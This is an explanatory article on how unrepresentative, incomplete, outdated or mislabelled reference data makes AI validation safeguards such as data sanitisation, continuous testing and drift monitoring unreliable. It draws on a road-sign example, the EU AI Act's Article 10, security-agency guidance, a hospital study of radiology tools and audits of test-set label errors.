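# Ground-truth baselines for AI validation: how unrepresentative reference data defeats data sanitisation and continuous testing

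## Reference data and the safeguards that depend on it

In artificial intelligence (AI), reference data means the examples people use to judge a system or new data for it. Most examples come with an answer that someone has recorded as correct, and practitioners call these answers the ground truth. Developers also compute figures from the examples, such as an accuracy score, an average brightness or the share of inputs in each category, and keep them for later comparison. The reference data and these figures together make up a baseline.

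Two common safeguards, data sanitisation and continuous testing, depend on a ground-truth baseline. Data sanitisation removes or alters records that look abnormal, corrupt or malicious before a system uses them. Continuous testing repeats tests on a system after each change, or at intervals during use. Drift monitoring, a related safeguard, compares what a system has recently received or produced with the baseline and raises an alarm when the two differ. If the baseline leaves out some kinds of data, all three safeguards are unreliable for those kinds.

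### Training, validation and testing

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. To build a model that reads road signs, they collect photographs, ask people to record which sign each one shows, and run a program that adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs mostly match the recorded answers.

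Agreement on those same photographs proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorise them. Developers therefore split their collection, usually into 60–80% for training, 10–20% for validation and 10–20% for testing, according to *The Importance of Ground Truth Data in AI Applications* by Mozilla.ai, a company working on open-source AI tools. They fit the parameters on the training set and use the validation set for choices the training program does not make itself, such as how many passes to make over the data or how large each adjustment should be. Because they pick whatever scores best on the validation set, those scores are also slightly inflated, so they keep the test set aside until the end.

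The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinctions in law. Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, training data is used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to tune its non-learnable ones, and testing data to evaluate the system independently and confirm that it performs as expected.

Keeping the training, validation and test sets separate deals with memorisation but not with gaps in the collection itself. If developers draw all three sets from one pool of photographs, any kind of photograph missing from the pool is also missing from the test, so the gap doesn't lower the test score.

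The term "ground truth" comes from remote sensing, where people visited a place to check what a satellite image or aerial photograph appeared to show. Machine learning often lacks such a check. The label may come from a person looking at the same photograph as the model, and people disagree. In Mozilla.ai's example, annotators judging the sentiment of "The meal was fine" may call it neutral, slightly negative or positive. Ground truth is best thought of as a record of answers, some of which may be wrong.

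### A road-sign reader

In a hypothetical case, a camera system reads road signs for a lorry fleet, and its developers judge it against 1,000 reference images. The lorries then drive in conditions that look rather different from those in the images.

| Condition | Reference images | Share of reference data (P) | Share of images in operation (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 950 | 95% | 57% |
| Night | 50 | 5% | 38% |
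| Snow | 0 | 0% | 5% |

Even a careful team would end up with something like the second column if it photographed signs mostly during working hours, from spring to autumn.

P is the distribution from which the developers drew the reference data, meaning the kinds of input it contains and how often each occurs. Q is the distribution of operational inputs, the ones the system receives in use. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift. Here the shift is in the inputs, but it can also be in how common each answer is, as when the fleet moves from city streets to motorways and stop signs become rare. It can also be in which answer is correct, as when a government changes the speed limit that a particular sign stands for.

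A stratum is a group of inputs that share a condition, such as the night images. The night stratum is heavily underrepresented, making up 5% of the reference data but 38% of the inputs on the road. Snow is a coverage gap, a kind of input that occurs in operation but is absent from the reference data. Reweighting the 50 night images can partly correct their shortage, but it can't fill the snow gap because there are no snow images to reweight.

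### Where each safeguard consults the baseline

Security agencies now recommend all of these practices. The fullest statement is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its main audience is organisations that run AI systems, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) followed in October with guidance on the AI supply chain, which seven agencies from other countries co-signed.

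The NSA and its partners tell organisations to sanitise their data regularly, and especially before every process that adjusts a model's parameters. The techniques they list are filtering, sampling, normalisation (putting values on a common scale) and anomaly detection, in which an algorithm picks out statistically deviant records for removal. To identify these records, the algorithm needs a description of a normal record, which the baseline supplies. For the road-sign reader, a program might reduce the 1,000 reference images to a set of measurements, score each newly collected image by its distance from them, and drop every image beyond a cut-off. The program uses the baseline to score the images, and an engineer uses it again to choose the cut-off.

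Trust in such a filter rests on an assumption about data poisoning, which is deliberate tampering with training data to change what a model learns. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute, NIST (2025), explains that sanitisation methods rely on poisoned samples typically differing from regular ones. But a photograph of a snow-covered sign also differs from the regular ones. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, warns that aggressive filtering can remove rare but valid samples, which for this fleet would be one image in twenty.

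Continuous testing uses the baseline twice. Engineers run the system on the reference images and score its outputs against the ground truth, then compare that score with the one recorded when they last approved the system. A fall beyond an agreed margin stops the release or starts an investigation. The NSA and its partners call for verification and validation each time new data or user feedback enters the model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends initial and periodic tests because a deviation from expected results can be a sign of poisoning or drift. The change log in its *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists advice on testing performance among the key additions in a March 2026 revision. The method works for some threats. NIST notes that poisoning intended to degrade a whole model usually shows up in standard metrics such as accuracy, because the damage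 is so large.

Drift monitoring starts with operational inputs. A program computes the same statistics on last week's images from the lorries, for example, that the developers computed on the reference images, and compares the two. This takes much less work than testing because last week's images need no ground truth, but it also means that an alarm is evidence of a difference in the data, not of an error by the system. The NSA and its partners define data drift as change in the statistical properties of a system's inputs, and give the example of a feed that switches from miles to kilometres. They also give the example of a company merger that changes who normally accesses which files, so that a security model mistakes ordinary work for a threat. This second example goes beyond their definition, because the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. Their rule of thumb for interpreting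 an alarm is that slow change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack, but the first snowfall of the winter would also change the lorries' images abruptly.

### What the guidance asks of reference data

Most of the NSA sheet concerns integrity, meaning assurance that nobody has altered the data. Its advice on integrity is concrete and includes digital signatures, cryptographic hashes and named encryption standards. The agencies only briefly address whether the data resembles what the system will encounter. They ask for training data "representative of the totality of the information relevant to any given topic", for training, development and evaluation sets that do not overlap, for attention to edge cases, and for wider coverage of real-world scenarios.

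"Any given topic" is an odd target because the fleet needs data that resembles Q. A worldwide archive of road signs in all weathers might represent road signs very well and still get the proportions wrong for this fleet. The closest the agencies come to a procedure is advising readers to compare the distributions of the training and test data to see whether drift is occurring. That is sound if "test data" means fresh inputs from operation, but if it means the held-out part of the original collection, the comparison will find nothing because neither set contains snow.

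The Australian guidance comes closer to the problem, warning that anyone who compares live results with a standard or historical dataset must protect that dataset, because poisoned or otherwise compromised reference data would make the comparison invalid. The warning is correct, but it is again about tampering. The 1,000 road-sign images could pass every checksum and carry valid signatures and still contain no snow. Elsewhere, the guidance lists data that "may not clearly represent the problem" as a risk and suggests correcting an "uneven sample distribution" during preprocessing. Balancing the strata can help a model learn, but a reference set with equal thirds of day, night and snow would not match this fleet's roads either.

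European law states the requirement more directly. Article 10 of the AI Act requires training, validation and testing sets for high-risk systems to be "relevant, sufficiently representative", in the wording quoted in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* by Davenport (2025), who convenes the European standards group working on that article. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits "sufficiently", which is the difficult word because someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough. Companies have longer to work that out than they expected, because in June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*).

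Practitioners report that they often lack the material these comparisons need. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists problems including a shortage of high-quality ground-truth datasets, uncertainty about how to set performance baselines and the thresholds for acting on a deviation, and difficulty detecting drift at all. It also cites research finding that correct answers for live inputs are often late, expensive or unavailable. In the lorry fleet, for example, nobody records which signs the camera passed.

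### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on these safeguards alone can be put in four steps.

1. The safeguards work by comparison with reference data.
2. Reference data often differs from operational inputs.
3. Where it differs, the safeguard's result rests on no evidence.
4. The safeguard does not reveal the difference by itself.

If all four hold, a system can pass every check and still fail on the road, and its test results will look the same as those of a system that works. The road-sign reader's score on its 1,000 images is the same whether it can read every snow-covered sign or none.

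Each premise is open to dispute, though.

Many safeguards compare records with a trusted sample, but some do not. NIST describes methods that split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote, so that a few poisoned records can affect only a few votes. These methods don't filter records by whether they look normal. A checksum also doesn't need a sample of typical data, because it compares a file with its publisher's copy.

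How often reference data differs from operational inputs, and by how much, varies from one setting to another. A fleet operator who samples images from the lorries' own cameras throughout the year could keep P quite close to Q. Rao and colleagues cite research in which deployed models performed worse than they had in testing, but this can have causes other than the data, such as how people use the system.

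"No evidence" is the strongest of the four phrases, and it is too strong for the night images, because fifty photographs are some evidence about night driving, though thin and underweighted. The phrase fits snow much better, because the test score doesn't support the claim that the model can recognise signs in snow. An engineer might still infer this from outside the reference data, since the model has learned the shapes and colours of signs, snow leaves much of both visible, and similar systems have coped before. That inference may well be correct.

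The most obvious objection to the last premise is that drift monitoring exists to reveal differences. A monitor that compared image brightness with the 1,000 reference images would have a good chance of noticing that 38% of the fleet's images come from night driving, compared with 5% of the reference images. It might miss the snow if snowy daytime scenes are about as bright as the rest. If the engineers instead took their baseline from the fleet's first year on the road, a second year just like the first would raise no alarm, even though the reference images still contain no snow.

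## What it means for reference data to represent operational inputs

The road-sign fleet's 1,000 reference images include too few night scenes and no snow. Most people would call both faults "unrepresentative", yet reweighting can help only with the shortage of night scenes. People tend to use the word for four properties, though a dataset can have any one of them and lack another. Reference data is representative if each kind of input makes up the same share of it as of operational inputs, complete if it has no coverage gap, correct if its recorded answers are right, and current if it is still true of today's inputs.

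| Property | A dataset that has it | What the dataset lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 1,000 images drawn at random from the fleet's own cameras over a year, none of which happens to show a very rare sign | Completeness |
| Complete | Equal thirds of day, night and snow | Representativeness |
| Correct | Accurate records from a drug trial with no vaccinated patients | Completeness |
| Current | Last week's camera images, with answers from a careless annotator | Correctness |

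Strictly speaking, a coverage gap is also an error of proportion, because a kind of input that should have some share of the reference data has none, but that share can be tiny. If a sign appears in one operational image in 100,000, a reference set without it is incomplete even though its proportions are almost exactly right. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats completeness and representativeness as separate properties in its planned objectives for machine learning in aviation. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that applicants would have to write down requirements for both, then confirm that the test data meets them across all the conditions in which the system is meant to operate.

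*What does it mean to be "representative"?* (Rudolph, Zhong et al., 2022) discusses the drug trial in the table, a real trial of the antiviral molnupiravir. Of the patients who received the drug, 6.8% went to hospital or died within 29 days, against 9.7% of those on placebo. The trial enrolled only unvaccinated adults, but the people who might take the drug included vaccinated ones. Even if the records are accurate, the two percentages apply only to the unvaccinated.

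Another of their cases shows data going out of date. Researchers in New York used health registries to compare vaccinated adults with unvaccinated people of the same age. They estimated that the vaccines were 93.4% effective against COVID-19 infection in the week of 1 May 2021 and 73.5% effective in the week of 10 July, by which time the Delta variant had spread. The May figure no longer held in July, although nobody had made a mistake in collecting it. Protection against hospital admission did not fall over the same weeks, so the May data was still good for estimating that.

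### Representative of what?

Statisticians have complained about the word for decades. In 1979 and 1980 William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller wrote four papers on what people mean by a "representative sample". Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, list five senses from that work, all of which someone could apply to road-sign images:

- A seal of approval. The developers call the images representative and give no reason.
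- The absence of selective forces. Nothing about the way the developers collected the images favoured some over others. Photographing in working hours fails this test.
- A miniature of the population. The images are 57% day, 38% night and 5% snow, like the fleet's inputs.
- Typical or ideal cases. The set holds a few clear photographs of each sign.
- Coverage. Day, night and snow all appear, in whatever proportions.

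*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) includes a sixth meaning, in which "representative" is a placeholder for a sampling method that the writer then specifies. Kruskal and Mosteller recommended this use, but Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard prefer that developers name a measurable property, chiefly "reflection" (the miniature) or coverage.

They also looked at what dataset builders mean by "representative". Among 108 papers that introduced datasets in a 2021 track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, 61% used the coverage sense, 38% appealed to an absence of selective forces and 14% used the miniature sense. Ten papers asserted that their data was representative without explaining why. Of 32 such papers at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, 84% used the coverage sense and 31% the miniature sense. The percentages overlap because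 a paper could use several senses. A developer who chooses a published dataset as reference data because it is described as "representative" may well get variety without the right proportions.

The two aims conflict. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard describe one measure of coverage, Shannon entropy (−Σ *s* log *s*, where *s* is each category's share of the data), which is highest when all the shares are equal. With natural logarithms, the fleet's reference images score 0.20 and its operational inputs 0.84, while equal thirds of day, night and snow score 1.10. The equal set is good for testing how the system copes with each condition but misleading for estimating how often it fails. Entropy also depends on which categories someone has listed. If the list contains only day and night, a set split equally between them gets the top score, and snow is left out of the calculation.

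In machine learning, a held-out test set represents only the collection it came from. Chasalow and Levy (2021) point out in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* that a model that does well on such a test set may still have learned a pattern that doesn't hold where people use the system, yet the field uses "generalisable" for success in either setting. They also warn that the word "representative" lends authority. Their example is *Middletown*, Robert and Helen Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a town "as representative as possible of contemporary American life" but left its Black residents out of their results. Newspapers and churches then treated the findings as a description of the whole country.

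Rudolph and colleagues argue that calling a sample representative is meaningless unless one names the population it represents. They count a sample as representative of that population if either the estimate or its interpretation carries over. The estimate carries over if the same measurement on the population would give the same number, within a margin of error. The interpretation carries over if the general conclusion holds, even though the number differs. For example, the finding that the system reads signs worse at night would probably hold for a fleet in another country, though the exact error rates would probably differ. Someone who wants to set an alarm threshold or approve a release usually needs the estimate to carry over.

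For a baseline, then, the population is Q, on particular routes over a particular period, but developers often do not know Q before the system is in use. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that if the distribution of the population is unknown, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents it. EASA's anticipated approach avoids this problem by judging data against a distribution prescribed for the input space, which a statistician can check with standard goodness-of-fit tests. But these tests compare the data with the specification rather than with Q, so if the specification gives snow a share of zero, the fleet's images can pass the test for snow.

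Baltes and Ralph note that no sample size can overcome a bias in the sampling frame, the list or source from which a sample comes. For example, a team that photographs signs only from spring to autumn could take a million pictures and have no winter scenes.

### The rare but dangerous input

Suppose the developers have a perfect sampling frame, a full year of images from the lorries' cameras, and draw 1,000 at random. If 5% of the images show snow, the chance of drawing no snow images is about 5 in 10²³. The absence of snow from the real reference set must therefore come from how the developers collected the images, not from chance.

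A random sample is likely to miss rarer inputs. Suppose a temporary sign directing traffic onto the opposite carriageway appears in one image in 100,000. A random sample of 1,000 images will contain no example of it about 99% of the time. The developers would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of getting at least one, and a single example would give them very little information about the error rate. A fleet that processes a million images a day would encounter the sign about ten times a day.

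So a proportional sample, the simplest meaning of "representative", will nearly always miss an input this rare. The developers can deliberately collect 50 examples, but then the sign makes up almost 5% of the reference set instead of 0.001%. Whether that makes the set more or less representative depends on which of Kruskal and Mosteller's senses of the word one uses.

In probability sampling, a sample may deliberately over-represent some groups, provided the statistician knows each unit's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. Chasalow and Levy trace this approach to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman, who applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling and estimation rather than to the sample. An AI developer can use much the same method by collecting enough examples of each kind of input to measure the error on it, then weighting those errors by how often each kind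 occurs in operation.

Weighting has a limit, though, because an error rate counts every mistake equally. If the system misreads the carriageway sign every time, its overall error rises by 0.001 percentage points, which is too small to notice in any average over Q. The developers have to report the error rate for the dangerous stratum separately, or weight each mistake by the harm it could do.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

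P and Q may match on the day of approval but later diverge, and the remedy depends on what has changed. If *x* is an input and *y* is its correct answer, changes are usually classified by which part of the relationship between *x* and *y* stays fixed.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. For example, if the lorries start driving more at night, more of the photographs will be dark, but the correct label for a 50 km/h sign will still be 50 km/h. The system's error rate can still change, because it may make errors more often on the inputs that have become more common.

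In label shift, the frequency of each answer, P(*y*), changes, but the distribution of inputs with a given answer, P(*x* | *y*), stays the same. The fleet's move to motorways is an example if the few stop signs it still encounters look like the old ones.

In concept shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer. For example, a system that must report the speed limit in force may be given a photograph of a sign that has no number and means "the national limit applies". If the government cuts that limit from 100 to 90 km/h, the photograph stays the same but its recorded answer becomes wrong.

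Reweighting can help with covariate shift and label shift, because the recorded answers remain correct and only the proportions are off. It doesn't help with concept shift, where someone has to relabel the data. Real changes seldom fit just one of these types. A move to motorways also brings higher speeds, larger signs and different backgrounds, so the remaining stop signs may not look quite like the old ones. Snow is an extreme case of covariate shift, in which Q contains inputs that have zero probability under P.

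The ordinary method of training and testing a classifier assumes that the reference data represents operational inputs. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician David Hand's view that this assumption is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, but it supports the premise that reference data often differs from operational inputs.

### From strata to an operational error rate

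When the shift is mainly one of proportions, developers can work out what it does to an error rate. Divide the operational inputs into strata that do not overlap and together cover everything. Then

*operational error = Σ (operational share of the stratum × error in that stratum)*

with the sum running over all strata. The same formula gives the test score if one puts in the strata's shares of the reference data. Suppose the road-sign reader misreads 2% of signs by day and 20% at night.

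| Stratum | Error | Share of reference data | Adds to reference error | Share in operation | Adds to operational error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2% | 95% | 1.9 points | 57% | 1.1 points |
| Night | 20% | 5% | 1.0 point | 38% | 7.6 points |
| Snow | Unknown | 0% | 0 | 5% | 0 to 5 points |
| Total | | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 8.7% to 13.7% |

On the reference images, the system makes 19 mistakes by day and 10 at night, or 29 in 1,000, an error rate of 2.9%. With the operational proportions, day and night alone contribute 8.7 percentage points. Snow adds nothing if the system reads every snow-covered sign and five points if it reads none, so the operational error rate is between 8.7% and 13.7%. That is three to nearly five times the test result, although the system's error rates by day and at night are unchanged.

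Leaving snow out and scaling the other strata up to 100% replaces the range with a single estimate. Day then has a share of 60% and night 40%, which gives an error rate of 9.2%. This is a good estimate for conditions without snow. Using it for the whole fleet implicitly assumes that the system also misreads 9.2% of signs in snow, and the reference set contains no evidence about that.

Reweighting can correct wrong proportions, but it can't fill a coverage gap. In the formula, snow has an operational share but no measured error to multiply it by. Narrowing the five-point range requires new images from snowy roads or an argument from outside the reference data. Even a modest number of images would help considerably. If the system misread 30 of 100 randomly chosen snow images, the best estimate of snow's contribution would be 1.5 points.

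The bounds of 8.7% and 13.7% also treat the measured error rates for day and night as exact, although the night rate is imprecise. With ten mistakes in 50 images, the 95% confidence interval for the true night error rate runs from about 11% to 33%. Night images make up 38% of operational inputs, so they contribute between roughly 4 and 13 percentage points to the overall error rate. For this fleet, the small night sample creates more uncertainty than the missing snow images. Reweighting gives the few night images more influence but adds no information.

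The formula also works only if the night images in the reference set resemble the nights the lorries drive through. If all 50 show lit city streets and the lorries mostly use unlit country roads, 20% is the wrong number to put in the formula. According to Rudolph and colleagues, researchers in medical studies can carry results over from sample to population stratum by stratum, even when the strata differ in size between the two, provided they have measured every characteristic that affects the result. Night can therefore be treated as one stratum only if nothing else about the night affects the result much. Otherwise it contains a coverage gap that the table above would not show.

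### What Article 10 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on three of the four properties. The wording in force appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under Article 10(3), training, validation and testing data for high-risk systems must be relevant to the system's intended purpose and "sufficiently representative" for it. The data must also be complete and free of errors, but that duty applies only "to the best extent possible". Recital 67, part of the Act's preamble, explains that the standard covers labels, so wrong reference answers count as errors in the data (extract in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026).

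Article 10(4) requires data to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as the intended purpose requires. Article 10(2) requires providers to formulate their assumptions about what the data is supposed to measure and represent, which comes close to requiring them to specify what the data should be representative of. They must also identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. For systems developed without training a model on data, these duties apply only to the testing data.

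The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording. Regulation 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, and its official text is available on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. Its main change to Article 10 is to move the rules on using sensitive personal data to detect bias into a new Article 4a. Paragraphs 2 to 4 are unchanged. The regulation also sets the postponed start dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their designs change significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

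A road-sign reader in a lorry would mostly fall outside these duties, because the Act leaves vehicles largely to vehicle-safety law, but it is a useful test of the wording. Article 10 contains no threshold or measure for deciding whether a reference set with 5% night images is "sufficiently" representative of roads with 38%. It also does not specify whether "representative" has the miniature or the coverage sense, though listing "complete" separately suggests that it is about proportions. The article ties the duty to the intended purpose, so much depends on how the provider describes that purpose. If a provider declares that its system is for dry daylight, its reference set has no snow gap and no shortage of night images. That is a reasonable way to comply if drivers do switch the system off at dusk.

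Article 10(3) does not require data to be current. Article 10(2) lists updating only as one of several data-preparation steps for providers to manage. The pressure to keep data current comes indirectly from Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

Article 15 also requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use, so the choice of test set matters. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) argues that the test set must represent the real distribution of inputs, since otherwise the scores do not indicate how the system will perform in use. The fleet's developers could honestly measure accuracy on their 1,000 images and declare 97.1%, when accuracy on the road is between 86.3% and 91.3%. Article 13 offers some protection because it requires the instructions to list known and foreseeable circumstances that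 may affect accuracy, which here would include night and snow.

Outsiders would struggle to check whether reference data is representative. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls the requirement in Article 10(3) difficult, though not impossible, because of phrases like "sufficiently" and "to the best extent possible". An auditor checking whether training data represented a group of customers would need the full dataset or a large random sample of it, and existing policy often does not require that much access. Even with full access, the auditor would need to know what the system receives in operation to make the comparison.

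A planned European standard, prEN 18284, may provide some of the missing definitions. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, the standard defines metrics and methods for assessing dataset qualities such as representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. The entry does not mention timeliness. Work began in September 2024, and the standard was still a project in August 2026.

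## Errors in the reference answers

When the road-sign reader's output differs from the recorded answer on 29 of its 1,000 reference images, the developers count 29 mistakes by the system, though some may be the annotators' mistakes. If the system and an annotator misread a sign in the same way, the developers count the system's answer as correct.

### Where the answers come from

Ground truth usually comes from a measurement, a later outcome, an expert, a vote or another model. Any of these can differ from what the user needs to know.

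Even measured reference answers can be wrong, because they depend on what the instruments happened to capture. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a catalogue of fresh craters on Mars. Its compilers counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the spot from before and after the impact, so they probably labelled some fresh craters "not fresh". Medical tests can be judged against faulty references too. Laboratories can confirm *Campylobacter*, a gut infection, by growing the bacteria from a sample, but this method misses some infections. When a better test detects one of them, its correct result looks like a false alarm. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated*, a study of 623 patient samples, found that treating the culture as the truth made all the tests under comparison look worse than they were.

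Later outcomes are often closer to what the user cares about, but they arrive late and only for some cases. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) points out that a biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer, but most patients never have one. If a patient never comes back, the hospital may record a successful treatment when the patient got worse and went elsewhere. The paper also gives the example of a recruitment tool whose ground truth for a good candidate is passing the interviews, when the employer wants someone who will do the job well for years.

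Expert answers can lose information when they are put into a dataset. Högberg and colleagues trace a popular mushroom dataset to a field guide, from which its compiler took the labels "edible" and "poisonous". Mushrooms of unknown edibility were labelled poisonous, which is sensible for foraging, but users of the dataset can't tell which ones they were.

A majority vote records what most annotators call something. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped label ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and they may not all have understood a category the same way.

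Developers increasingly get reference answers from another model, which is cheap but introduces that model's mistakes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examines a test of medical calculations for which GPT-4 extracted some figures from patients' notes. In one case, GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physiologically impossible value. Other reference answers were produced by faulty code, or were given for questions that could not be answered from the patient's notes.

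### Five tools in one hospital

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how a major US hospital tested its suppliers' claims when deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. From January to November 2019, they observed 31 meetings in the radiology department and 23 managers who were making the decision, many of them practising radiologists.

Most of the tools had a score called the AUC, which is the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The brain tumour scores instead measure how well two outlines overlap.

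| Tool | Reported score | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
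| Cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |
| Urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the disease | Four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Cancer on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's opinion |

None of the tools met the managers' expectations in the pilots. Some of the failures had nothing to do with labels. For example, the brain tumour tool included half the scalp in one outline, which no expert would accept. Its developers had used clean research images, while the hospital's were messier, so this difference is a plausible cause.

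The bone age labels were in doubt. Radiologists estimate a child's skeletal age by matching a hand X-ray to pictures in an atlas, and hospitals use different atlases. A tool's estimates can therefore closely match those of its developers' radiologists but differ from those of a hospital's radiologists, even if neither group has made a mistake.

Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the labels recorded experts' verdicts but left out how experts reach them. A radiologist reading a mammogram at this hospital would always look at the patient's earlier images, yet the radiologists in the mammogram tool's evaluation had not seen any. The 2021 and 2023 accounts differ on whether biopsies or those radiologists supplied the tool's ground truth. The biopsies may have supplied the labels and the radiologists the human score to beat, in which case the tool led the radiologists by 0.11 partly because they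 lacked images they would normally use.

The study can't show how much of the tools' disappointing performance came from the labels, because its account of the pilots is qualitative and each pilot changed the patients, images and labels at once. For the two breast tools, the hospital's labels were mostly weaker than the developers', since one radiologist's opinion is less reliable than a biopsy for identifying cancer. Some of the tools' apparent errors in the pilots may therefore have been the radiologist's mistakes.

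The hospital went ahead with three tools anyway. It had no good existing way to outline tumours or judge bone age, and the chest tool only moved urgent cases up the queue for a radiologist to read.

### What wrong labels do to a score

For a task with two possible answers, such as whether a photograph contains a stop sign, the effect of wrong labels is easy to calculate. Suppose the system is right with probability *a*, a label is wrong with probability *e*, and the two kinds of error are independent. The system's output matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question must be the same. So

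*measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e*

With *a* = 0.98 and *e* = 0.05, this comes to 0.931 + 0.001, or 93.2%. A perfect system would score 95%. Anyone who knows *e* can calculate *a* from the measured accuracy, since *a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). Medical statisticians have similar methods for tests judged against an imperfect reference. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two of them, both of which require the reference's own error rates.

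If the systems' errors are independent of the annotators' errors, wrong labels lower a good system's score and shrink the gap between two systems, but the better one still tends to score higher. When they aren't independent, the worse system can rank first. Suppose annotators regularly overlook stop signs half hidden by branches and record "no stop sign". A system trained on their labels may learn to overlook those signs too. In the table below, one system's errors are independent of the annotators' and the other has learned all of the annotators' mistakes.

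| System | Right where the label is right (95% of images) | Right where the label is wrong (5%) | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 98% | 98% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| Learned the annotators' mistakes | 98% | 0% | 93.1% | 98.1% |

The worse system outscores the better one by almost five points. This can easily happen when developers split one labelled collection into training and test sets, because the same annotators' habits affect the labels in both.

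*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that, across applied fields, errors in the reference answers usually make a classifier's accuracy look too low if they are independent of the classifier's own errors, and too high if the two are strongly correlated. In a constructed example in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96% because it tends to miss the same patients as the reference test. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) provides experimental evidence from datasets with realistic human mistakes added. With the more challenging kinds of mistakes, measured performance appeared to rise as mistakes were added, while performance on clean test labels fell.

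To check the assumption of independence, someone else has to label a sample. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tests a classifier whose training and test labels both came from one language model. A model from a different family that did not see those labels agreed with them on 96.5% of the 1,065 test items. Counting the classifier as right when it matched either labeller raised its accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%. This is mildly reassuring, but two language models may well share some mistakes, and a human labeller would have been a stronger check.

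### Audits of test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) checked the labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio, which researchers had long treated as correct. An algorithm flagged items whose labels looked wrong based on a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged labels were errors by this standard.

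The error rate averaged at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. ImageNet's was about 6%. These are lower bounds because nobody checked the unflagged items.

Correcting the labels didn't change how models ranked on the two image benchmarks that Northcutt and colleagues studied in detail. But on the mislabelled items, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often, because they had learned the annotators' habits. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled items rose by just 6%.

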